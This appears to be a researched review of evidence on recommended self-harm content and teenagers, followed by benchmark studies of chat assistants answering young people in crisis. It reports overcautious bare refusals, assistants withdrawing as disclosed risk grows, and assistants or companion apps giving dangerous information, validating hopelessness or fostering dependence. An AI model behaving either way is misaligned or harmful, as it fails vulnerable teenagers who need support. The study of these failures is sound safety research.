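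The time until the first harmful video adds little to what the percentage of harmful videos already shows. On YouTube, Eltaher and colleagues' younger accounts were shown their first harmful video after an average of three minutes and six seconds. Each video was played for about 20 seconds, and 15% of the videos were harmful. If harmful videos were scattered at random, the first would appear on average around the seventh video, a little over two minutes in. The short wait is therefore not separate evidence that the platform targets children.

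Between October and December 2024, TikTok removed more than 153 million videos for breaking its rules, and YouTube removed nearly 9.5 million. These totals are evidence of effort, but they don't measure how much harmful content remained in teenagers' feeds, since a platform with more harmful uploads would also remove more.

Audits of every kind also go out of date. Eltaher and colleagues cite research showing that TikTok audit results are often hard to reproduce and stay valid only briefly, because the ranking system and the videos keep changing. The fall on Douyin and Kwai between July and October 2025 is an extreme case. An audit published that autumn using summer data would have been wrong by a factor of four or five.

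### Does the feed push, or do users pull?

A more fundamental objection to audits is that test accounts don't choose what to view as people do. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) starts from two findings that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Yet records of real people's behavior suggest that they mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as links on other websites.

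In one simulation, users value some items more than others, and the system learns from what similar users choose. Extreme content is a niche taste, so most simulated users skip it when they have something they like better, and the system learns to recommend it less. A user who accepts every recommendation still drifts towards it. An audit using accounts that behave this way can therefore find a path to extreme content that hardly anyone takes.

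Some evidence suggests that harmful videos also appeal to only a minority of viewers. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,492 short videos that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had recommended to profiles posing as children and teenagers. The more distressing a video was, the fewer views and likes it tended to have. On Douyin, harmful videos received half as many likes as harmless ones, and on Kwai they received 11% fewer. Likes are an imperfect measure of interest, because someone may watch a video about self-harm to the end without wanting to like it.

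Personalisation can even reduce exposure. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared several recommenders on items that carried content warnings. The one that recommended the most popular items amplified warnings about blood and gore the most. The personalised one recommended fewer items with warnings than users had in their histories. However, these tests used past records, so the recommendations could not affect what users did next, which is what drives the feedback loop.

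The amplification paradox is a good reason to doubt that feeds lead ordinary teenagers steadily towards self-harm videos, but it is less reassuring about vulnerable teenagers. If the system learns to show niche content to the few who watch it, those few will see more of it even as most people see less. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues were also explaining partisan and false content, which users in their model could decline by choosing something else. A short-video app plays the next video automatically, so the user can swipe it away only after seeing some of it, and the system may count a few seconds of shocked attention as interest.

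"Demand" is also a misleading word for what someone watches in a crisis. A girl who lingers on videos about hopelessness at two in the morning is paying attention to them, but the next day she might wish she hadn't seen them. The feed made little difference if she would have searched for the same videos anyway, but a large one if she would otherwise have gone to sleep. Audits with test accounts cannot distinguish these cases because they don't measure what a real user would have done without the feed.

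Audits can, however, hold an account's behaviour fixed and test whether exposure still changes. Zhou and colleagues tracked two accounts on Douyin and Kwai through the crackdown. The accounts kept the same settings and only watched passively, yet the share of harmful videos fell by more than three-quarters. The share also differed between platforms for identical accounts, at 3.7% on Kwai and 2.65% on Douyin. Demand from the accounts themselves cannot explain either difference. The platforms' choices about what to allow and recommend strongly affected how much harmful material was in the feed.

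In the TikTok audit, by contrast, the platform and the week were the same for every account, and accounts that lingered on mental-health videos saw two to four times as many of them as the others did. What users watch strongly affects how much of this material they receive, even when they never asked for it. The effects of a teenager's interest and a platform's choices therefore multiply. When a platform cuts the supply of harmful videos, the teenagers who linger on them stand to benefit most, because their feeds would otherwise contain the most.

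## Does recommended content make young people more likely to harm themselves?

A girl whose feed shows her a self-harm video might scroll past it, feel worse for a while, recognise her own trouble and tell someone, or hurt herself. An audit records only that the video appeared, and a viewer who comments that he wants to copy a video may never do so. To link recommendations to injuries, researchers need to know whether people who saw the content went on to hurt themselves more often than similar people who did not, and how many viewers would have found it without the feed.

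### What English students reported

The best figures on who sees such content come from *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a survey of 32,102 students aged 11 to 18 at 49 English schools and colleges, mostly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire, in early 2025. Of those who answered the question, 34.5% had come across self-harm content online in the past month. Of these students, 66.2% said it had appeared in their feed or as a suggestion, about 8% had searched for it, and about 8% had received it from someone else; they could choose more than one answer. This means that between a fifth and a quarter of all the students who answered had seen self-harm content in their feed or as a suggestion.

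Students decided for themselves what counted as self-harm content, so the third who reported seeing it may include some who saw only a recovery story or a charity's advice. In the 2023 round of the survey, around two-thirds of those who had searched for such content gave potentially positive reasons, such as finding support.

Students who had seen self-harm content were lonelier and had poorer mental health than those who had not. The table gives odds ratios for three groups, each compared with students who had seen no such content. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one of 2 would raise a 25% chance to 40%. The last two columns show the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire.

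| How students came across the content | Share of those exposed | Often lonely | Higher depression score | Higher anxiety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only without looking for it | 72.9% | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Only by searching | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| By a mixture of routes | 12.1% | 2.50 | 1.84 | 1.52 |

The students who only searched for the content had the strongest link with depression, and they also saw the content more often. But 27 times as many students only came across it without looking. If the content does harm, a small effect on that larger group could cause more injuries than a large effect on the searchers.

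### Why one survey cannot show direction

The students answered all the questions in one sitting, so the survey cannot show whether the distress or the exposure came first. This is a particular problem with recommended content because, as the TikTok audit found, an account that lingers on a topic is shown more of it. If depressed teenagers linger on self-harm content more than others do, they will see more of it even if it has no effect on them.

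A third factor could also explain the link. For example, a student whose close friend self-harms may be unhappy about it and may also see the friend's posts. Or the content may be making students more depressed. All three explanations could be true at once, and Bear and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate them. They also did not test whether students who had seen the content were more likely to self-harm.

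### What earlier studies found

*Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 studies published up to early 2019. Most analysed the images, videos and comments themselves, so they provide little evidence of what happened to viewers. Only three involved asking people who viewed or shared such images how this affected them, and these had 90 participants in total, mostly young women.

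Those participants described both harms and benefits. Some said that images had strengthened their urges, made self-harm seem normal or led them to compare themselves with others. Some said they felt less alone or calmer. In the largest of the three studies, about a third of participants described photographs as triggering, while in nearly half of the statements about reactions, participants called the photographs comforting or calming. The same person's reaction could vary from day to day with their mood.

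Two studies in the review looked for imitation over time, and neither found it. One examined the timing of self-harm posts on Instagram. The other found no increase in emergency visits for suicidal behaviour among Ontario's 11- to 17-year-olds after wide publicity about a teenager's death and a video she had made. But an effect on a small group could easily go unnoticed in figures for a whole province.

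Florian Arendt, Sebastian Scherr and Daniel Romer (2019) surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 in May 2018 and again a month later. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*, 43% had seen a self-harm post on Instagram, most of them by accident. Those who had seen one by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm at the second, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier self-harm. The exposure came before the reported self-harm, but people who were struggling in May may have seen more of these posts and still been struggling in June. The sample was also unusual, because more than 80% were women and the researchers recruited people through gaming sites and told them the survey was partly about suicide.

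Nearly a third of those who had seen such posts said they had copied what they saw. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, a survey of more than 5,000 people, about three-quarters of those with a history of self-harm said online content had led them to hurt themselves more severely. But about 95% of respondents had such a history, so this figure is weak evidence about young people in general. In the national survey *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content*, only a minority reported further self-harm because of what they had seen.

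These accounts deserve some weight because people know things about their lives that no data set records. But nobody can observe what they would have done without the content. Some participants in the review by Marchant and colleagues deliberately looked at images before hurting themselves, and they may already have intended to do so before they looked.

The largest body of earlier evidence concerns risks other than self-harm. *Social media use and health risk behaviours in young people* (Purba, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 126 studies of drinking, drug use, gambling and other outcomes, covering 1.4 million adolescents. Adolescents who saw posts about alcohol had 2.4 times the odds of drinking, and the association was stronger for posts by other users than for marketing. Peer influence could explain that difference, but so could the tendency of teenagers who drink to have friends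 who drink and post about it. The reviewers rated the certainty of the alcohol evidence as low, and 79% of all the studies in the review were one-off surveys.

### Following young people for a year

The most detailed recent study, *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard, 2026), surveyed 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22 twice, a year apart, about websites that encouraged suicide, self-injury or extreme dieting. The results below cover only people who reported no self-injury in the two weeks before the first survey, and they adjust for depression, anxiety and other differences.

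| When they reported seeing such websites | Estimated share self-injuring at the second survey | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| At neither survey | 10.2% | 1 (comparison group) |
| At the first only | 15.9% | 1.68 (0.90 to 3.13) |
| At the second only | 20.6% | 2.32 (1.30 to 4.15) |
| At both | 25.7% | 3.14 (2.05 to 4.80) |

The two highest figures partly share the English survey's problem. People in those groups reported a year's exposure and their recent self-injury in the same questionnaire, so some may have hurt themselves before visiting the websites. Exposure clearly came first only in the group that reported it at the first survey alone, and that group's result could be chance. But leaving out everyone who kept visiting such websites would be too strict a test. Combining the groups according to their size in the whole cohort gives a rough estimate of 23% for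 everyone exposed by the first survey and 11% for everyone else. Earlier exposure therefore seems to predict later self-injury.

It is less clear that the websites caused the self-injury. Young people who had not injured themselves in the past two weeks may have done so earlier, so many of the later cases may have been relapses. Seeing websites that encouraged suicide was not clearly associated with later suicidal thoughts, but those who saw them at both surveys had five times the odds of self-injury. If people were copying what the websites encouraged, the outcomes would probably match the content more closely. The pattern fits Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that repeated exposure may be a sign of distress.

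The study also provides little evidence about recommender systems, because its survey had no separate question about feeds. People who had found a website by accident were much less likely to report seeing one again a year later. This is mildly reassuring about chance encounters, but a feed can show the content again without the user looking for it.

More frequent surveys could help establish the order of events. *Self-Harm Content on Social Media and Proximal Risk for Self-Injurious Thoughts* (Hamilton, Untawale and colleagues, 2025) tracked adolescents' exposure week by week, and Bear and colleagues cite it as evidence that repeated exposure may raise risk in the short term. Comparing different weeks for the same teenager removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as family background, but a bad week could still lead to both more scrolling and self-harm.

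### Images in the laboratory

In *Attentional Biases and Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Urges in Adolescents* (2024), Goreis, Pfeffer and colleagues in Vienna directly tested the effect of images on 50 adolescents, half of whom had a history of self-injury. Each screen showed four pictures for up to a second, and half of the screens included one related to self-injury. Urges to self-injure rose considerably in the group with a history but not in the other group. Words about self-injury had no such effect.

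The adolescents who self-injured also looked at the self-injury picture first more than half the time, compared with the quarter expected by chance. This makes the English survey harder to interpret, because two students could scroll through identical feeds and the one who self-harms might notice and remember more of the self-harm content.

In a second experiment, Goreis, Lozar and colleagues tested whether rejection strengthens adolescents' reactions to such images (*Social exclusion alters attention and autonomic regulation in adolescents with nonsuicidal self-injury*, 2026). They randomly assigned 50 adolescents who had recently self-injured to a ball game in which the other players either included or ignored them. According to MedUni Vienna's *Social exclusion intensifies adolescents' reaction to images of self-injury* (2026), being ignored did not in itself raise the urge to self-injure.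 After participants viewed the images, the urge rose in both groups, and it rose more among those who had been ignored.

However, the researchers randomised only the game, and everyone saw the pictures. The excluded adolescents might have felt worse even after looking at landscapes. Showing half of each group only neutral pictures would have tested this. Both experiments also measured urges, which pass much more often than they lead to an injury.

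In *Impact of social media on triggering nonsuicidal self-injury in adolescents*, Goreis, Chang and colleagues (2025) questioned adolescents by smartphone for a week. According to the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), which paid for the research, distressing events on social media were more often linked to stronger urges to self-harm than distressing events offline. The events on social media included bullying and exclusion, so recommended videos may not have been the main problem.

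### Tics that resembled the videos

The evidence of copying is clearer for tics than for self-harm. From about 2020, clinics in several countries saw a surge of teenagers, mostly girls, who had suddenly developed tics. Tourette syndrome usually begins gradually in early childhood, affects more boys and starts with small movements of the face and head. These patients made large arm movements and shouted whole words or phrases. Doctors diagnosed functional tic-like behaviours, which are involuntary and distressing but have a different cause from Tourette's. Many patients had watched videos of people with tics, often on TikTok, and some repeated "beans", a word popular in those videos.

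The German cases are the most persuasive. Kirsten Müller-Vahl and colleagues in Hannover described patients who used the same unusual phrases as a young man with Tourette's who ran a popular YouTube channel. Stress alone could not have led strangers to the same phrases, so the videos almost certainly shaped the symptoms.

It is harder to say whether the videos made more young people ill. The surge came during the pandemic, when many teenagers were isolated, and a large share of the patients already had anxiety or depression. Without the videos, some might have developed another functional symptom, such as seizures or fainting. Others may have started watching tic videos after their own tics began, and a recommender system would then have shown them more. By 2023 clinics were reporting far fewer new cases, although teenagers were still using TikTok heavily, which suggests that the videos alone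 were not enough to cause the tics.

The same distinction applies to self-harm, since a video could change how a young person self-harms without changing whether they do.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At the end of her inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He declined to record a conclusion of suicide. He found that the online material had contributed to her death more than minimally, and that algorithms had selected some of it without her requesting it.

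The inquest had evidence that researchers rarely get. In her last six months, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them dealt with depression, self-harm or suicide. A child psychiatrist reviewed material she had seen and testified about its likely effect on her.

An inquest in England establishes who died and when, where and how, and the coroner decides on the balance of probabilities. It examines one death closely and has no comparison group. Inquests leave out teenagers who saw similar posts and came to no harm, and the English survey suggests there are a great many of them. An epidemiological study collects much less information about each person but can compare rates of harm between groups.

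An investigation of one death and a study of a whole population can give different answers without either being wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 teenagers would seriously hurt themselves in a year without seeing recommended self-harm content, and 120 would if all of them saw it. An investigator would find the content in the history of all 120, but nothing on their phones would identify the 20 additional cases. The content might also have affected the timing or severity of some of the other 100. A coroner could therefore reasonably find that the content contributed to a particular death, but that finding can't be used to calculate how often it does so.

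### The missing step

There is strong evidence that recommender systems expose young people to self-harm content, and moderate evidence that seeing self-harm images strengthens the urge to self-injure among adolescents who already do so. Evidence that recommendations lead to additional injuries is missing.

Suppose that the feed is the only reason why 22.5% of students see self-harm content, that these students would otherwise have an average risk of self-harm, and that seeing the content multiplies their risk by *k*. Then:

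amplification = 1 + 0.225 × (*k* − 1)

If *k* is 2, amplification is about 1.23, and if *k* is 1.2, it is about 1.05. If the content helps more people than it hurts, *k* and amplification are both below 1. Existing studies suggest that *k* is above 1 for some vulnerable adolescents, but they do not establish its average.

Deliberately showing teenagers more self-harm content would be unethical, but a platform could recommend less of it to a randomly chosen half of the teenage users who agreed to take part in a trial. If 0.5% of teenagers needed hospital treatment for self-harm in a year, the trial would need about 320,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of one-tenth. It would also need access to their medical records. Asking participants about self-injury would be easier. If 10% reported it, as in the unexposed group in the American cohort, about 14,000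 people in each group would be enough to detect the same proportional reduction.

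## How do chat assistants answer young people about dangerous stunts and self-harm?

In December 2021, a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. She and her mother had been trying simple physical challenges from a teacher's online videos. Alexa suggested a stunt that can cause a severe electric shock. Her mother was in the room and intervened, and the girl did not try it. Amazon said it had fixed the error.

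The stunt Alexa suggested came from an online article that warned people against it. Assistants often answer a question by searching for relevant text and passing on part of it, which engineers call retrieval. The search system scores each passage by how closely it matches the request. An article condemning a dangerous challenge can match a request for a challenge as well as an article recommending one, because both use the same words. The closest match is the sentence that describes the act, while the warning may be in the headline or a later paragraph. Alexa probably read out only the sentence describing the stunt, so listeners heard it as a suggestion.

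Someone who found the same article on a screen would also have seen the warning. Newer assistants usually read more of a page and write their own answer, so they are more likely to keep the warning. They can still lose it if the search returns only a fragment. The case also supports the advice in reporting guidelines to leave out how an act is done. If the article had warned parents without describing the stunt, Alexa would have had nothing dangerous to read out.

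The case is alarming because the girl had not asked for anything dangerous, but one case cannot show how often assistants make such suggestions. Researchers estimate this by asking assistants many questions and scoring the answers. Nearly all of these tests concern suicide and self-harm, not stunts.

### Tests with single questions

In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. They compared the answers with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. None of the three assistants directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between the lower levels of risk. Gemini often declined to answer even questions about basic suicide statistics.

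The Center for Countering Digital Hate published a more alarming result the same year. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and also sent the model 60 prompts repeatedly. They judged 53% of 1,200 answers harmful. The group chose the prompts to look for failures, so 53% is not an estimate of how often ordinary teenagers receive harmful answers.

Companies have since replaced the models used in both tests. The tests also relied heavily on isolated questions, whereas a teenager in trouble may start with homework, mention a bad week, and only later say something that would worry an adult. An assistant can answer each message acceptably and still miss the risk that the messages suggest together.

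### Missed support and harmful help

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 systems in 32,555 simulated conversations of up to 20 exchanges. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager. When a conversation reached a turning point, such as an offer of help, the researchers copied it and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as agreeing or refusing to tell a parent. The scenarios had 983 versions. Another language model scored the conversations against 22 criteria.

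The overall failure rate was 43.3% when the systems had no special instructions and 24.9% when they had a prompt written for teenage users. The prompt gave the user's age and included instructions to encourage support from trusted people, avoid emotional dependence and romantic roleplay, refuse harmful requests, and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help. The improvement was largest on behaviour that the prompt specifically mentioned.

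| What the system should do | Failures without the prompt | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not help with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Not encourage emotional dependence, and help reduce it | 54% | 15% |
| Not form a romantic or sexual relationship with the user | 26% | 5% |
| Recognise indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Check for suicidal intent and injury after recent self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

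The last two rows mostly show failures to provide support. The 75% means that after a teenager disclosed recent self-harm, the system usually failed to make the checks a clinician would make. It does not mean that three-quarters of systems encouraged self-harm, because encouraging it, helping with it or helping to hide it came under a separate criterion. Missing these checks is serious, since the teenager might need medical care or be at risk of suicide, but a warm reply that omits questions about an injury is much less dangerous than one that gives instructions.

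The scoring may also hide some improvement, because the criteria in the last two rows don't allow partial credit. If the prompt led a system to ask about an injury but not about suicidal intent, its answer would presumably still count as a failure. The emotional dependence criterion does allow partial credit, which makes the biggest improvement look more complete than it was. Failures on that criterion fell by 39 percentage points, but the share of responses that fully met it rose only from about 4% to 18%.

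The headline rates count the worst version of each scenario. If a system handled eight versions well and failed a criterion in the ninth, Mock and colleagues recorded a failure for the whole scenario. This is a sensible test of whether a safeguard is dependable, but the 43.3% is not the chance that any one conversation goes wrong. In a separate comparison of conversations in which the system offered outside help, systems without the prompt failed 19.9% of the criteria when the teenager accepted and 23.7% when she declined. Because the comparison excludes conversations in which the system offered no help, these rates may be lower than the rate for all conversations.

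Systems differed widely on the fourteen criteria that concerned acute harm, including suicide, self-harm, violence and abuse. Without the prompt, failure rates on these criteria ranged from 15% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 56% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the prompt, they ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 49% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. More computation also seemed to help. Muse Spark 1.3 had a failure rate of 34% with minimal reasoning before each reply and 26% with extended reasoning. If free versions of an assistant use less computation, teenagers who don't pay may get less safe answers.

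Nine of the systems save the reasoning they produce before replying, so Mock and colleagues could examine where it went wrong. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not include a plan for every step the criterion required, 58% failed. When it did both, 14% failed. Some of this difference may arise because obvious risks are easier to handle, but the results suggest that training a system to detect danger is not enough.

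Systems that deliberately left out a step usually did so because the teenager had already refused it. For example, if a teenager says she doesn't want to call anyone, the system stops suggesting it. Respecting a refusal is normally polite, but a counsellor worried about a young person's safety would look for another way to raise the subject.

### Companion apps and general assistants

Mock and colleagues tested the systems through APIs, the interfaces companies offer to programmers, where they can behave differently than in the apps teenagers use. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead tested the public products, including companion apps. Their dataset, MIRROR-Eval, contains 960 conversations in which a language model played one of six people, two of them teenagers. The model played each person at two stages, one with suicidal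 thoughts but no plan and the other with a plan.

An AI judge checked each of the 20 replies in a conversation for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. The harmful behaviours included giving dangerous information, playing down the user's distress, agreeing with hopeless beliefs and acting as a substitute for professional care. The protective ones included listening without judgement, referring the user to crisis help and encouraging contact with other people.

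| System | Harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, bully character | 17.4 | 87% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 15.9 | 85% |
| Character.AI, therapist character | about 15 | 93% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10% |

The companion apps did far worse than GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but the type of app doesn't fully explain the results. Grok, a general assistant, did about as badly as Replika. It accounted for about 60% of the harmful behaviours among the four general assistants, and without it their average would fall from 5.0 to about 2.7. Character.AI's result also depends on which characters were tested, since its users have created tens of millions of them. One of the three tested was hostile by design, but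 the best-friend and therapist characters, which a lonely teenager might choose, did almost as badly.

Companion apps also did worse than general assistants with the teenage users. When these users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation and general assistants averaged 4.2. Companion apps referred users to crisis help 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for general assistants.

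Recognising a crisis did not ensure a safe answer. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations, yet 83% of all its conversations contained five or more harmful behaviours. Liao and colleagues conclude that recognition was associated with safer answers in the general assistants, but the correlation they report is weak, at about −0.17. The analysis of saved reasoning in SAFE-Teen similarly found that noticing a risk helped little unless the system also planned how to respond.

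Once the user had a plan, the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Safety training may have prepared GPT-5.5 better for explicit danger than for vague distress. Some of Grok's rise could come from the judge, which may score conversations more harshly when the subject is explicit, but that would not explain why GPT-5.5's share fell.

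Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. This figure is sensitive to small errors by the judge, which checks each of 20 replies for nine behaviours, making 180 checks per conversation. If just one check in 280 wrongly flagged a harmful behaviour, the judge would report at least one in almost half of conversations that had none. Such errors are a much less likely explanation for the counts of five or more.

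### How little is known about stunts

All 960 MIRROR-Eval conversations concern suicide, and none of SAFE-Teen's 22 criteria is specifically about stunts. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring answers about dangerous challenges. Its test, QH-Bench, includes 715 single questions in Chinese, divided into 50 groups. One group combines dangerous challenges with outdoor risks, transport risks and unprotected experiments. Across 13 models, an AI judge rated 48.7% of the answers in this group as making the risky act easier to carry out or encouraging it at least slightly.

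That is close to the 49.2% for the group of questions about missed crises and failures to refer people to help, so these models seem to handle the two subjects about equally badly. But the group that includes challenges has only 15 questions, and because the benchmark has five questions for each scenario, perhaps only five of them are about challenges. To pass on safety, an answer had to at least add no risk, and it could fail merely by playing down a danger.

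The models were also fairly small and old, and none was a current version of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The best gave risk-enabling answers to 15% of the 715 questions and the worst to 59%, so an average over all 13 is a poor guide to any particular assistant. The judge was probably too strict. When a person rescored 150 answers and conversations from QH-Bench, the two disagreed on 40, and the judge's score was lower on 38 of those.

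Other tests of child safety include stunts but don't report a separate result for them. KORA, a public benchmark, groups dangerous stunts with violence and weapons, and viral challenges with gambling and high-pressure spending. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports that the average model failed in nearly half of KORA's scenarios. Telling the models they were talking to a child of a particular age raised the scores for physical safety and online safety by 27 points each. Either improvement could have come entirely from topics other than stunts.

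KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* has the same problem. It covers 11 consumer apps and 26 risks, with four conversations per risk for each app, or 1,144 in total. Overall, 47% of the conversations received a failing grade. If this test also groups viral challenges with gambling and spending, that category has 44 conversations across all the apps, and only some of them would be about challenges.

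*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists the imitation of hazardous behaviour as one of the main risks that its 1,283 prompts test, but it has no prompt category for imitation among 13- to 18-year-olds. The categories about copying games are for younger children. The results are scores for general qualities such as safety and age-appropriateness, so they do not show whether an assistant would talk a 14-year-old out of a stunt.

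Researchers have scored tens of thousands of conversations about suicide and self-harm with current systems, using criteria that clinicians helped to write. For stunts, they have asked older models only a few questions, mixed with questions about other dangers. This gap matters because stunts pose different problems. A teenager asking about a stunt may be cheerful and confident, so an assistant trained to look for distress would find none.

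A useful test would separate the reasons why a young person might ask. They might want something fun to do, as the girl with the Alexa did, or they might have seen a video and want to know whether the stunt is safe. Others might intend to try it, or have a friend who is already hurt. The test should also give the assistant search results that include articles warning against the stunt, and check whether its answer includes the warning. It should score more than refusals, because otherwise an assistant that refused to help the injured friend would score well.

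### When refusing does harm

Refusing to answer can be the wrong response to a young person looking for help, although it is the simplest way to avoid giving dangerous information and many benchmarks treat it as safe. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. When nothing showed that the user was a child, 83.8% of answers to questions about self-harm involved a refusal without adequate guidance, compared with 25.1% of answers across all topics.

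For *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed chatbot answers to 19 professionals who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Some thought that a bare refusal could leave a child worse off. One said that a student who has always felt alone and finally asks for support may conclude that asking is pointless if they get none. The professionals preferred answers that acknowledged the young person's feelings, asked about the situation and directed them to a trusted adult.

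They also criticised some answers that did offer help. Many were too long for a child to read, and some gave advice before finding out what was wrong. Telling a child to talk to a parent could be dangerous if the parent was the problem. Arif and colleagues found that, where a family member might have been causing the harm, 24.6% of the tested models' answers recommended a parent or relative without checking whether that person was safe. KORA reports that Meta AI gave a teenager with an eating disorder the number of a helpline that had closed in 2023, an error that would be missed by simply checking whether the answer included a helpline number.

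An assistant can also withdraw from a conversation without openly refusing to help. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played clients who revealed one risk factor after another to an open model called OLMo-2-32b, which produced 829 answers. The more risk factors a client had revealed, the less likely the model was to invite further conversation. Clinicians advise the opposite, and research cited in the paper suggests that asking about suicide may even reduce suicidal thoughts. The study tested only one model, from early 2025, and the simulated clients were not specifically teenagers.

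Refusals can also affect far more young people who don't intend to try a stunt than people who do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 young people ask an assistant about a stunt and 20 of them intend to try it. A filter refuses 90% of the 20 and wrongly refuses 5% of the other 980. Of the 67 people refused, 18 might have been hurt, and the other 49, nearly three-quarters, wanted a warning, first-aid advice or help with a school project. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens next. Refusing achieves little if the 18 go straight to a video site, and it could do harm if one of the 49 has an injured friend.

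An assistant can decline to explain how to do a stunt but still say plainly that people have been badly hurt, ask what the user has seen, and suggest something else to do. It can likewise refuse to give details about self-harm while offering practical support. Only answers like these get the top score on QH-Bench. But all of the benchmark's questions are about risky situations, so it cannot show whether an assistant also refuses harmless questions.

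An overcautious benchmark can make this problem worse. Cha and colleagues give the example of a child-safety test that treats a question about the effects of drinking too much at a party as unsuitable. A teenager might ask this because she is worried about a friend. Training a model to do well on such a test could raise its score while making it less useful to her.

### Simulated teenagers and AI judges

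Simulated users make large tests possible and spare real teenagers from exposure to dangerous answers. They also let researchers change one thing at a time. Mock and colleagues could hold a conversation fixed and vary only whether the simulated teenager accepted help, which nobody could do with a real person in distress.

Simulated teenagers may not talk like real ones. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager in SAFE-Teen as very realistic in seven of 12 assessments and mostly realistic in the other five, but no adolescents checked the conversations. Real teenagers use private slang, make jokes that hide distress, and stop replying when an answer bores them, whereas a simulated teenager continues until the scenario ends. The simulated users in MIRROR-Eval were set in Singapore and sometimes used the local variety of English, which may affect systems' answers in ways that do not apply elsewhere.

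Twenty exchanges are also too few to show what happens over months. An emotional bond with a companion app may develop slowly, and an assistant may answer differently once it has a record of earlier conversations. KORA tests apps with their default settings, which is how many children first use them, but its conversations are short too.

AI judges add their own errors. When a majority of clinicians agreed on a decision in SAFE-Teen, the AI judge matched them 91% of the time, but most of these decisions were that a criterion did not apply. Only 58 comparisons tested how well the judge scored answers to which a criterion did apply, an average of fewer than three for each of the 22 criteria. Its agreement with the clinicians on those 58 was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.55 over the full set of decisions.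 They disagreed, for example, about when an assistant should ask about risks the teenager had not raised. This is a disagreement about what good care looks like, so better software cannot settle it.

Liao and colleagues asked six experts to review MIRROR-Eval's definitions of harmful and protective behaviours, but the experts' approval does not show that the judge applied the definitions correctly. A judge might also favour models from its own developer. SAFE-Teen used a Claude model as its judge and MIRROR-Eval used a GPT model, yet in both tests the GPT and Claude systems did better than Gemini and Grok on suicide and self-harm. The versions differed, but because judges from rival companies agreed, favouritism is unlikely to explain the broad ranking.

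Neither a person nor an AI model can tell from a transcript how a real child would have reacted. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) sorts the risks in child-safety benchmarks by whether they concern the system's output or the user's state. It classes KORA's fear and distress category under output, even though the child would be the one in distress. A teenager might still call a friend after reading an answer that scores badly, or might not read a high-scoring answer because it is too long.

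The tests also cannot measure how often young people encounter such answers, because researchers choose the scenarios. If only one in 1,000 conversations is difficult and an assistant fails half of those, one in 2,000 goes wrong. With a million conversations a day, that would still be 500 failures. Working out the real number requires data on what young people ask. AI companies hold that data, and KORA has called on them to share it in anonymous form.

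## Do chat assistants raise or lower self-harm among young people?

There is little direct evidence on whether talking to an assistant makes teenagers hurt themselves more or less often. Researchers have surveys of how many young people turn to assistants when they are distressed, transcripts and reports from people who say chatbots harmed them, claims made in lawsuits, and a few studies of chatbots built for mental health.

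### How many young people ask

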